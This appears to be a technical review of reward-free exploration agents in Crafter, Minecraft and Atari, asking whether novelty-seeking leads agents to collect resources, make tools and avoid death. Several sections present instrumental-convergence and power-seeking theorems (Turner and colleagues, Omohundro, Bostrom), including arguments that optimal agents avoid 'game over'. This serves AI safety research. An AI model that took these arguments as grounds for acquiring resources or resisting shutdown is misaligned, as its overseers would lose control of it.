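# Resource and tool acquisition by reward-free exploration agents in Crafter, Minecraft and Atari

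## How agents explore without a task reward, and what the three games allow

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Usually a designer ties the reward to a task, such as scoring points in a video game. In reward-free exploration, the designer sets no task, and the only reward comes from the agent's own experience, with higher rewards for experience that is in some sense new. In Crafter, a small survival game modelled on Minecraft, agents trained this way cut wood and build tables from it, although no reward is tied to either.

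In Crafter, an agent rewarded only for novelty collects wood and places tables more often than one that acts at random, though most of its episodes still end without a table. Hafner (2021) tested this in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, the paper that introduced the game, with ten separate runs of a million steps each. The novelty-seeking agent collected wood in 49.6% of its episodes (an episode is one life, from a fresh start to death or a time limit) and placed a table in 16.7%, compared with 24.4% and 4.4% for the random agent. Why a novelty reward leads to these behaviors depends on the formula for the reward and the rules of the game.

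### Reward, coverage and entropy

A task reward is the score or signal that a designer supplies for doing a chosen task; much of the literature calls it extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a signal computed from the agent's own experience, for instance from how unfamiliar the present image is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the total reward at time t as

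r_t = e_t + i_t

with e_t for the task reward and i_t for the intrinsic one. Reward-free exploration sets e_t to zero throughout training. The game may go on keeping score, and researchers may read the score afterwards as a measurement, but it never reaches the agent.

State coverage is how many distinct states an agent visits and how evenly it visits them. State entropy puts a number on this:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

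where p(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, who compare adults, children and agents in Crafter, obtain p(s) by plain counting: visits to s divided by visits to all states together. Suppose two agents have both visited the same four states.

- 25% of the time in each state: H = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39
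- 97% in one state and 1% in each of the others: H = −0.97 × ln 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.17

The value 1.39 is ln 4, the most that four states allow. To get beyond it an agent has to find a fifth.

Exploration depends heavily on the state representation, the description of the game that determines whether two situations count as the same. If it includes the player's inventory, standing before a tree with no wood and standing there with one piece of wood are different states, so chopping the tree can lead to a new state. Chopping does not change the state if the representation includes only the player's position.

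Some further terms concern what an agent gains by exploring. Acquisition means collecting items, making tools or opening areas, whatever the reason for doing so. An option is a future state or course of action that the agent can still reach from where it is: a player with a pickaxe has the option of mining stone. Empowerment measures control. Lidayan and colleagues define it, for a state s, as

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

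Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If four actions lead with certainty to four different states, empowerment is ln 4, again about 1.39. If a wall blocks all four, it is zero. None of the exploration signals described below contains a term for empowerment or for the number of options, so an agent that gains either does so as a by-product.

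### Random network distillation

A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward that is high for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The oldest kind, which suits games with few states, keeps a table of visit counts n(s) and rewards the agent with 1/√n(s), which is 1 on the first visit to a state and 0.1 on the hundredth. This method works poorly with images because the same image rarely appears twice.

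Random network distillation, or RND, which was the method behind the wood and the table above, replaces the count with a prediction error. Burda and colleagues use two neural networks. The target network receives random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x), and the numbers have no meaning beyond being a fixed function of the image. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent collects, and training pushes its output f̂(x) towards f(x). The error that remains is the bonus:

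i_t = ‖f̂(x_t) − f(x_t)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a familiar scene yields a small bonus and an unfamiliar one a large bonus. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. As they raised the other digit's share of the mixture, the error on fresh examples of that digit fell. Ordinary gradient training did not generalise well enough in this test for the predictor to copy the target network exactly, which would have removed the bonus even for unfamiliar scenes.

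RND uses a meaningless target to avoid a problem that arises when an agent's reward is its error in predicting the next image. Such an agent can get stuck in front of anything random. The standard example is a television showing static, where every frame is a surprise and watching never makes the next one easier to predict. RND's target is a deterministic function of the current image, which removes this source of error. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes RND's bonus as inconsistent and proposes a variant that draws the target's output from a normal distribution to fix this.

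Reinforcement learning normally adds up future reward only to the end of the episode, so an agent that dies loses the reward for any novelty it would have found later. Burda and colleagues instead continued the sum past death into the next life, so that dying only sends the agent back through the familiar opening of the game. In their runs without task reward, agents explored more this way. They also mention an argument that the usual episodic sum can leak information about the task. Hafner used the non-episodic sum for the reward-free agents in Crafter, so those agents have less reason to avoid dying than they would under the episodic sum.

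### Prediction-error curiosity

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) also has the agent predict what happens next, but deals with randomness differently. Its example is leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of each leaf, and the leaves don't affect the agent, yet an agent that predicts raw pixels would keep getting reward for watching them.

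Their remedy is to predict in a filtered version of the image. An encoder φ compresses each observation into a vector of features. An inverse model then takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action led from one to the other. Encoder and inverse model train together on this guessing task, and because leaves are useless for working out which button the agent pressed, the encoder has no reason to retain them. A separate forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action a_t and predicts the features of the next observation. Its error, scaled by a constant η, is the reward:

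i_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The encoder serves as a state representation, so two situations that differ only in what it discards are treated as the same. An inverse model is not the only way to obtain an encoder. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on this kind of reward alone in the Atari games and several other environments, and compared encoders based on raw pixels, random features, inverse-dynamics features, and features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images.

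### Plan2Explore and expected information gain

The software computes both bonuses described so far only after the agent reaches a place, and by then the place is less surprising. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built Plan2Explore to look for novelty in advance.

The agent first learns a world model, a network that summarises past observations in a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change under each action. It also trains an ensemble of small predictors, five in the original experiments, that each predict the features of the next image from the same internal state and action. The predictors start from different random weights and are trained on the data in a different order, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations. The agent's reward is the variance of these predictions. For a given feature,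 the variance is 2.5 if the five predictors return 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and zero if they all return 2. The agent trains its exploration policy on sequences generated by the world model, uses that policy to act in the real game, adds the new data to its store and retrains everything.

The variance stands in for expected information gain, the amount that the next observation h should teach the agent about the right model parameters w:

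I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H(h | s, a) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. H(h | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain even if it had the right parameters, which is noise. Sekar and colleagues give every predictor the same fixed variance, which makes the noise term constant, so the agent only has to maximise the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction. That entropy has no convenient formula, but it grows as the predictions move apart, so their spread is a usable substitute. A coin toss therefore doesn't keep attracting the agent, because with enough data all five predictors settle on the same average outcome and stop disagreeing, even though each toss remains unpredictable.

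Plan2Explore was designed for simulated robots and later applied to Crafter. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robotics paper, still lists it among the main ways of exploring with a world model.

### APT and the nearest-neighbour estimate

Active Pre-Training (APT) tries to maximize state entropy directly. Calculating the entropy H requires p(s), but nobody can tabulate how often each possible image occurs. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) avoids estimating p(s) by measuring how far apart the agent's experiences are.

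They first train an encoder that turns each image into 15 numbers, a point z in a 15-dimensional space. The training is contrastive: the software shifts an image slightly and alters its colours to make two versions of it, and the encoder learns to place those two closer together than either is to any other image in the batch. Then comes a result from statistics. Where points lie densely, each has a near neighbour, and where they lie sparsely the nearest ones are far off. For n points in a space of d dimensions, the entropy of the distribution they came from is, up to constants, proportional to

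Σ ln ‖z_i − z_i^(k)‖^d

where z_i^(k) is the k-th nearest neighbour of point z_i. Each point contributes one term to the sum, and so the sum can serve as a stream of rewards. For every step in a batch drawn from its memory, the agent receives

i = ln( c + (1/k) Σ_j ‖z − z^(j)‖^d )

with the inner sum running over the k nearest neighbours and c fixed at 1 to keep the logarithm well behaved. A state whose neighbours are all close earns little, and an outlier earns a lot.

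*APS* (2021), which builds on the method, notes that the k-th-neighbour estimate converges to the true entropy as the number of points grows. But agents are rewarded with a modified form, which Liu and Abbeel averaged over neighbours and added the constant to because this gave steadier results. The batch is also drawn from stored experience, so its spread reflects the agent's history and only partly its latest behaviour.

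### Which of them maximise entropy

Only APT has state entropy as its objective, and it uses the entropy of encoded states, which can differ a good deal from the entropy of situations in the game. Plan2Explore maximises the entropy of its ensemble's prediction about the next image. This is large where the agent has something left to learn, but it doesn't measure how evenly the agent divides its time among states. RND and prediction-error curiosity reward only novelty, though they may well raise coverage as a side effect.

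If an agent had already seen everything, its RND bonus would fall towards zero everywhere, and so would Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus. APT would still reward the agent for moving among states that lie far apart. A theorem about agents that maximise state entropy therefore applies fairly directly to APT, and to RND by analogy at best.

Researchers classify exploration bonuses differently. Pathak and colleagues separate bonuses for novel states from bonuses tied to prediction error, whereas Lidayan and colleagues treat prediction error as a form of information gain and place APT under entropy.

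### The rules of Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game seen from above. Hafner wrote it as a research tool that keeps many principles of Minecraft and runs fast enough to give results in hours. Every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 × 64 cells, made up of grassland, forest, lakes and mountains with caves. An agent therefore cannot memorize a route, and any walk in a new world takes it through an unfamiliar arrangement of terrain, whether or not it collects anything.

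In Crafter, the agent sees only a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. The upper part shows the player's surroundings, up to four cells to the left and right and three cells up and down. The lower part shows the player's health, food, water and rest levels, along with the materials and tools the player carries. Adding a piece of wood to the inventory therefore changes the image from which RND computes its bonus.

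Crafter has 17 actions. Four move the player, one does nothing, one puts the player to sleep, and one, called "do", acts on whatever the player is facing and is used to chop, mine, drink, eat and fight. Four place a stone, a table, a furnace or a plant, and six make tools. An action has no effect if the player does not meet its requirements.

In Crafter, the player's food, water and rest levels fall steadily. The player restores them by eating cows or grown plants, drinking from lakes, and sleeping where monsters can't reach. When any of the three levels hits zero, health begins to drop. Zombies on the grassland and skeletons in the caves also reduce health, and lava kills instantly. At night, more zombies appear and the view becomes narrow and noisy. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps, and the next one begins with an empty inventory. The game was deliberately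 designed so that a player cannot survive by doing nothing.

Hafner scores agents by 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a cow or waking up after sleep. By a simple count, 16 of the 22 consist of collecting a material, making a tool or placing an object. An agent with access to the task reward gets +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point. A reward-free agent gets neither, and the achievements serve only to describe what it did. The success rate of an achievement is the share of all training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, clumsy early episodes included. An overall score combines the 22 success rates s_i, in per cent:

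S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

The logarithm gives weight to rare achievements. Finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none raises the score far more than collecting wood in 95% instead of 90%.

### From wood to diamond

A technology tree is the order in which materials and tools make further materials and tools available. Crafter's begins with trees, which the player can chop with bare hands, and the requirements for building are these:

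| To make or place | The player must stand near | The player must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Table | – | wood |
| Wood pickaxe or wood sword | table | wood |
| Stone pickaxe or stone sword | table | wood, stone |
| Furnace | – | stone |
| Iron pickaxe or iron sword | table and furnace | wood, coal, iron |

The materials have requirements too, so the list forms a tree. Stone requires a wood pickaxe, so a player must build a table before collecting any. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe. To get one, a player collects wood, builds a table, makes a wood pickaxe, mines stone, builds a furnace, and then makes the iron pickaxe with more wood and with coal and iron from the mountains. Players have to repeat some of the early steps because later items use up the same common materials. Even the five human experts whom Hafner recorded, who had practiced for several hours, collected a diamond in only 12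 of 100 games.

Some later experiments use Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of the same game. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, rewrote Crafter so that the game and the agent's training both run on a graphics processor. On one machine they measured about 406,000 steps per second, against 1,580 for the original. The rules are nearly identical, though the rewrite caps the number of creatures alive at once and generates terrain with a slightly different kind of noise. Differences in input and training length matter more when comparing results. Craftax-Classic offers a symbolic input that gives the agent its inventory as numbers, while agents in Crafter have to read it from an image. Because the game is fast, researchers also train agents for much longer, up to a billion steps compared with Crafter's standard one million. Craftax without the suffix is a much larger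 game with nine floors and 65 achievements, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent reaches only 18% of the maximum reward.

### Minecraft and the Atari games

Minecraft, the commercial game that Crafter imitates, is a three-dimensional world of blocks that players can dig up, carry and place. Each new world is different and practically endless. The technology tree has the same shape as Crafter's but more steps. Logs become planks, planks become sticks and a crafting table, and these lead to a wooden pickaxe, then stone, iron and diamond. Minecraft is also slow to run. Matthews and colleagues measured 133 steps per second in a common research version, even with random actions and no learning.

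The Atari games are console titles from the late 1970s and 1980s that researchers run in an emulator. They are nearly deterministic, so an agent sees the same layout every time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple whose first level has 24 rooms. Keys open doors, and a misjudged jump is fatal. Points are so far apart that many agents trained on the score never find any.

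The other three Atari games, Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, offer less to acquire. In Breakout the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, knocking bricks out, and loses a life for each missed ball. Pong is table tennis, and whoever misses the ball concedes a point. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy vessels, picks up divers, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Breakout and Pong have no inventory and no tools, so an exploring agent can show little there beyond keeping the ball in play.

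The wood and the table may show that exploration in general favours acquiring resources and options, because materials and tools let an agent reach states it otherwise could not. The result may instead come from how people built these games and their state descriptions, in which nearly every new thing to see or do requires collecting something first.

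## The view that exploration in general leads to acquiring resources and options

Under the first interpretation, Crafter is one example of a wider pattern that should appear in any world where tools give access to new places or activities, regardless of who designed it or what they intended.

### The gateway argument

Exploration methods reward an agent for reaching many different states, either directly, as in APT, or through a bonus for unfamiliar ones. A hallway with five doors leads to more of a building than a cupboard does, so an agent that has to keep finding new rooms benefits from passing through the hallway. Tools and materials often give access to new states too. In Crafter, for example, the agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone. Death and confinement cut the agent off from states it has not yet visited. So an agent that is good enough at earning its exploration reward will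 collect materials, make tools and avoid dying, without being rewarded specifically for any of these.

The steps about tools and death are less secure than the others. The step about tools depends on the world, and it fails for items that no later item requires, such as Crafter's swords. The step about death depends on what happens afterwards. If death is final, the agent can never reach the states it has not yet visited. Hafner's reward-free agents in Crafter lost little more than their tools when they died, because novelty found in the next life still counted towards their intrinsic reward.

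### A door and a tool

Suppose an agent can stand in four positions, and six more are behind a locked door. A tool that opens the door is in one of the four. Suppose also that the state includes only the agent's position, not whether it holds the tool, and that travel time doesn't matter.

- Door shut: the highest possible entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, with a quarter of the time in each position.
- Door open: it is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, with a tenth of the time in each.

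An agent that maximises state entropy has to fetch the tool to raise entropy above 1.39. The objective has no term for tools, and the whole gain comes from the positions behind the door. Even if the agent spends only a tenth of its time behind the door, entropy rises to about 1.75, provided the time on each side is spread evenly over the positions there.

A novelty bonus gives a similar but temporary incentive. If the agent receives a count-based bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a position, and has already visited each of the four positions a hundred times, visiting all four again earns a total of about 0.4. Visiting the six new positions behind the door for the first time earns 6. After a hundred visits to each of those, their bonuses also fall to about 0.1 each, and the tool has lost nearly all its value to the agent. Under state entropy, the tool keeps its value throughout training.

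An agent can also pass up a gateway that would greatly increase its coverage because the gateway is too far away. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future reward, multiplying it by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for 0.7%. If fetching the tool and opening the door takes 500 steps, the six new positions are worth only about 0.04 at the start, less than revisiting the four familiar ones.

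### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A similar, older argument concerns agents with ordinary goals. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom, suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as getting money, help with a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They mention that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent both to finish the game and to satisfy its curiosity.

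Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, worlds in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. The worlds they consider have a finite number of states. A reward function R gives every state a fixed number, and an optimal policy is a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state s as

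POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V*_R is the discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from s onwards, and E averages over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end the agent gets whatever number that state has, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). With γ close to 1, an agent permanently confined to the four positions would have a POWER of 0.80, and one that could still open the door would have about 0.91.

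Turner and colleagues work out what most reward functions favour by taking any one of them, shuffling which state receives which reward, and counting how many shuffles make each choice optimal. If going right leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything available on the left, then under some conditions on the layout, going right is optimal in at least as many shuffles as going left. They prove a similar result about where agents that maximise long-run average reward end up, and it applies to the door. If all ten positions carry different rewards, the best position is behind the door in 60% of the shuffles, and in each of those an optimal agent fetches the tool.

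Their example for death is Pac-Man, the maze game in which ghosts kill the player. They treat "game over" as a state the player can never leave. A player who walks into a ghost ends up there at once, while one who turns away can still end up in thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

The theorems support avoiding death better than they support collecting things. In the limit where an agent is so patient that delay doesn't matter, picking up a tool adds nothing to its POWER, because it could already reach everything the tool makes possible. Losing the tool for good, or dying, does reduce POWER. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents accumulate resources, but they don't prove it. Moving towards more POWER also isn't always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On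 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The move towards less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, against 1/3 for the other, because the route to greater POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

### A single fixed objective

A result that holds for most reward functions may not hold for a particular one. In the door example, 40% of the shuffles give the agent no reason to touch the tool. Researchers who train an explorer also don't choose its objective at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some shuffles are far more likely to occur in practice than others.

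Exploration rewards also fall outside the theorems because the theorems assume that each state's reward is fixed, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks with every visit and state entropy depends on how the agent divides its time. With fixed rewards, an agent never earns more by alternating between two states than by staying in one of them. The agent that fetches the tool in 60% of the shuffles can then stay in its highest-reward position forever, where its long-run state entropy is zero, while an entropy maximiser has to keep moving among all ten positions. Treating the agent's whole record of visits as part of the state could turn a novelty bonus into a fixed reward, but then no state would ever recur, and theorems about finite worlds would no longer apply.

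The gateway argument holds despite this objection because it follows from the objective and the map, not from the theorems. If every position counts as a distinct state, opening the door raises the maximum possible entropy, regardless of which position has the highest reward. This makes an explorer a more favourable case than an agent with a randomly chosen goal, whose highest-reward position may well be on the near side of the door. But the conclusion depends on the state representation, because opening a door that leads only to states the representation treats as familiar doesn't raise the maximum entropy.

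### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems about POWER apply to optimal policies, but the policy an agent learns in training may not be the best possible. The theorems also assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world, whereas a player in Crafter sees only a small part of a much larger map. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for learned policies, but leave the proof to later work.

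*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It covers any procedure that uses an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, to produce a decision. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. For example, suppose a version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death, an apple and a cherry. A player who values death at 10, the apple at 5 and the cherry at 0 chooses death. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes the player choose a fruit. Each setting that leads to death therefore corresponds to two that lead to survival, so four of the six ways to assign the numbers keep the player alive. In general, if each setting that favours group A can be turned into n different settings that favour group B, with no overlaps, then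 at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof works by counting settings and does not assume that the agent reasons well.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge and ask whether an agent leaves the first room of the temple. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the agent may be in other rooms, have other scores and carry other items. A perfect planner would therefore leave under most reward functions. The reward functions that make it leave outnumber those that make it stay by roughly the ratio of outside screens to inside ones. Part of that ratio comes from the inventory display, which turns one room into several screens depending on what the player is carrying. Turner and Tadepalli call the argument semi-formal and did not train agents to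 test it.

The learning agents get a reward that adds up the items they hold at the end, with a different positive weight for each kind. The agent can get a key in the first room, and it can also get a sword in the next three rooms to the right. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room. If the weights are swapped so that the sword is worth more, an agent that knows how to reach the sword will go and get it. Because the designer rewards items directly, the example shows that leaving the room is useful for getting reward, but it doesn't show an agent acquiring items for what they let it do.

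All this requires an agent that can leave the first room. DQN, a well-known Atari learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to do so, and therefore no choice of weights can redirect it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be much more retargetable because it can discover the rest of the level and remember how to return to places it has found. On this account, an agent must explore before it can seek power, because it cannot learn to prefer options it never finds.

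A reward-free agent has no adjustable task reward. Turner and Tadepalli describe two procedures that ignore their setting. The "stubborn" one always picks the same outcome and is not retargetable, while the other picks among all outcomes at random and so always favours the larger group. An exploration objective also ignores the task setting. Whether it resembles the stubborn procedure or the random one depends on what it rewards and how well the agent has learned, and cannot be determined from the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that training an agent with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward in new situations. An agent trained for novelty may end up with a habit, such as chopping at trees, that no longer leads to anything new.

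### Agents that maximise their future paths

Another line of theory begins with a reward-free objective and so avoids the step from most goals to one. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future as varied as possible. From state s, it maximises

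V(s) = E Σ γ^t [ α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ]

H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the state that follows, and α and β are weights. When α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that picks each of nine actions with equal probability earns ln 9 ≈ 2.20 per step. After death, the only action left is to stay dead, so every later step earns zero. The formula therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid death, because a longer life has more steps on which to earn entropy.

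One test of this idea used a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in a corner. At each step, the agents could choose from up to nine moves and lost one unit of energy, and they died when their energy ran out. In episodes of 50,000 steps, the maximum-occupancy agent built up its energy, entered all four rooms and headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and a random walker starved before it had covered much of the arena. In another test, a simulated mouse with the same kind of objective lured a cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. This mouse circled the obstacle about equally often in both directions, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

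These agents collect a resource without being rewarded for it, as the gateway argument predicts, but none of them makes a tool. They collect the resource because they would otherwise die. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that internal states such as energy, and states of no return such as starvation, are critical to the interesting behaviour, and they built both into the simulations themselves. In the grid worlds they also computed the best policy from the known rules, so those results show what the objective favours but not what an agent would learn. They did train a simulated four-legged robot with this objective. It learned to walk without any task reward, and in a version with an energy store it went directly to a distant food source before wandering off.

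The objective also differs from state coverage in when it gives the agent a reason to open the door. Suppose every position offers the same number of moves and nothing can kill the agent. With β = 0, a maximum-occupancy agent already earns the maximum on every step by choosing moves at random, whether the door is open or shut. It therefore has no reason to fetch the tool, while a state-entropy maximiser must. The tool becomes valuable to the maximum-occupancy agent if the far side offers more actions or contains food. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* attributes the seemingly purposeful behaviour of such agents to their long horizon, which stops them from maximising entropy greedily at each step. Here too, a long-sighted agent accepts a few predictable steps if they lead to many varied ones.

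According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), rewarding states matter because they let the agent go on living and exploring. This reverses the usual account, in which curiosity matters because it helps the agent obtain reward.

The best-known claim that tool use can arise without a goal comes from a physical version of this idea. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, simulated objects under a force that pushes them towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths. A particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. In simple simulated versions of standard animal-intelligence tests, the objects behaved in ways that Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* compares to tool use and social cooperation. Nothing in these simulations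 learned or explored. The force already contained information about which futures were open, whereas an agent in Crafter has to find that out by trial and error.

The physics also drew criticism. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, considered a system that moves in discrete time steps under random pushes of equal strength everywhere. Its path entropy, the uncertainty about its future path, is then the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. In continuous time, he argued, the entropy depends on a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that such systems maximise the diversity of their accessible futures "only partially true". Kappen's objection weakens the case for treating the 2013 simulations as evidence of a general law, but it does not apply to the door example, where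 the number of reachable positions depends on whether the agent has the tool.

### Curiosity, control and open futures

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim most directly that curiosity itself leads to power-seeking. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly, and Self-AIXI, a variant that learns by predicting its own actions. They argue that such agents acquire control over their surroundings even when it brings no immediate reward, because control reduces uncertainty and keeps options open. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the one where it can do more.

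Their derivation gives less support than this suggests. In simplified form, it rests on the equation

variational empowerment = I − D(π*, ζ)

I is ordinary empowerment, the information that actions carry about what follows. D measures how far the agent's present policy ζ is from the optimal policy π*. As the agent learns, D falls to zero and the left-hand side rises toward I, but the derivation does not show that I, the part that measures control, grows. The optimal policy π* is the one that earns the most task reward, so with no task reward every policy is optimal and the equation gives the agent no direction. Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses about the world include the true one. Their conclusion may still be right about agents that seek empowerment, but it doesn't follow for RND or APT.

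One recent exploration method builds something like the gateway idea into its reward. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for actions that reveal little about which states will follow. They use the method in Craftax-Classic as well as in simulated robotics. In its idealised form, the average reward is

H(S_f | s, a) + E[ln p(S_f)]

where S_f is a future state and p(S_f) is how often that state occurs in the agent's stored experience. The entropy term is large when many futures are open. The other term favours futures that the agent has already met, which discourages it from chasing meaningless noise.

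In the door example, suppose the stored experience covers all ten positions evenly. An agent with the tool, whose future is spread evenly over the ten, gets a reward of ln 10 − ln 10 = 0. An agent confined to the original four gets ln 4 − ln 10 ≈ −0.92, so the reward favours having the tool. If the agent has never been through the door, its stored experience covers only four positions, and the reward is ln 4 − ln 4 = 0 with or without the tool. This reward therefore gives the agent no reason to pick up the tool until it has opened the door at least once, by chance or because some other novelty drew it there.

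## The view that the games produce the result

In the door example, the agent fetches the tool because the map's designer put six positions behind a door that the tool opens. On the opposing view, agents in Crafter collect wood and place a table for the same reason, and exploration leads to acquisition only where a designer has tied new states to items, tools and survival. Someone who holds this view can fully accept the gateway argument. The disagreement is about how common gateways are outside games and how much easier games make them to find.

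### Games designed for curious players

*Exploring Curiosity in Games* notes that designers have often used curiosity, by intuition, to keep people playing. In a typical game, players who do well see new rooms and enemies, while those who do badly go back to the start. Progress and novelty then coincide, so an agent that seeks only novelty will look as if it is trying to win.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* reports that curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of its Atari games, depending on the encoder. It attributes this to game designers being, like architects and gardeners, "very good at setting up curriculums". This is an explanation after the fact, because the experiments did not vary the design of any game. In some games the curious agents did worse than random play, either because the score had little to do with exploration or because they explored inefficiently.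 When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they learned to prolong the rallies, which scores no points for either side.

In Crafter, the designer's help is easiest to see in the controls. A player next to a table can turn wood into a pickaxe by pressing one button, and even Hafner's random agent made one in 0.3% of episodes. A person starting with a tree and no tools would need a long series of careful movements, most of which lead to nothing new, and discounting would greatly reduce the value of such a distant reward.

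Defenders of the general view can reply that real environments also have gateways, even though nobody designed them. A boat gives access to the far bank of a river even if nobody planned the river. Gateways are therefore not peculiar to games, but the objection about distance remains. Natural gateways may be too far apart for an agent to find by trial and error, and the steps toward them may not look new.

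Designers also don't always succeed in leading agents onward. In early versions of Craftax, where every achievement was worth one point, agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out, although most of the game's floors are underground. Matthews and colleagues responded by raising the reward for harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8 points. They also tested three exploration bonuses on top of the task reward, in ten runs of a billion steps each. None of the bonuses improved the agents' reward, and E3B, which rewards novelty within each episode, lowered it significantly. However, the E3B agents ate home-grown plants more often than any others, an achievement that the best-scoring agents ignored. Because these agents were also learning from the task reward, the experiment doesn't show what agents rewarded only for novelty would do, but it does show that seeking novelty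 doesn't always earn more points, even in a close relative of Crafter.

### Hunger, thirst and monsters

Hafner made Crafter dangerous because, he writes, a player in earlier environments can often survive by doing nothing, which allows degenerate solutions to intrinsic objectives. For example, in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), an agent rewarded for familiar observations learned to stand still in a maze where nothing moved, a strategy that would make it starve in Crafter.

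A sceptic can therefore say that Hafner built a need for food, water and shelter into the game and then observed agents meeting it. Without thirst, water would be no more useful to a player than other scenery. With thirst in the game, the RND agent drank water in 52.1% of its episodes, against 9.3% for the random agent.

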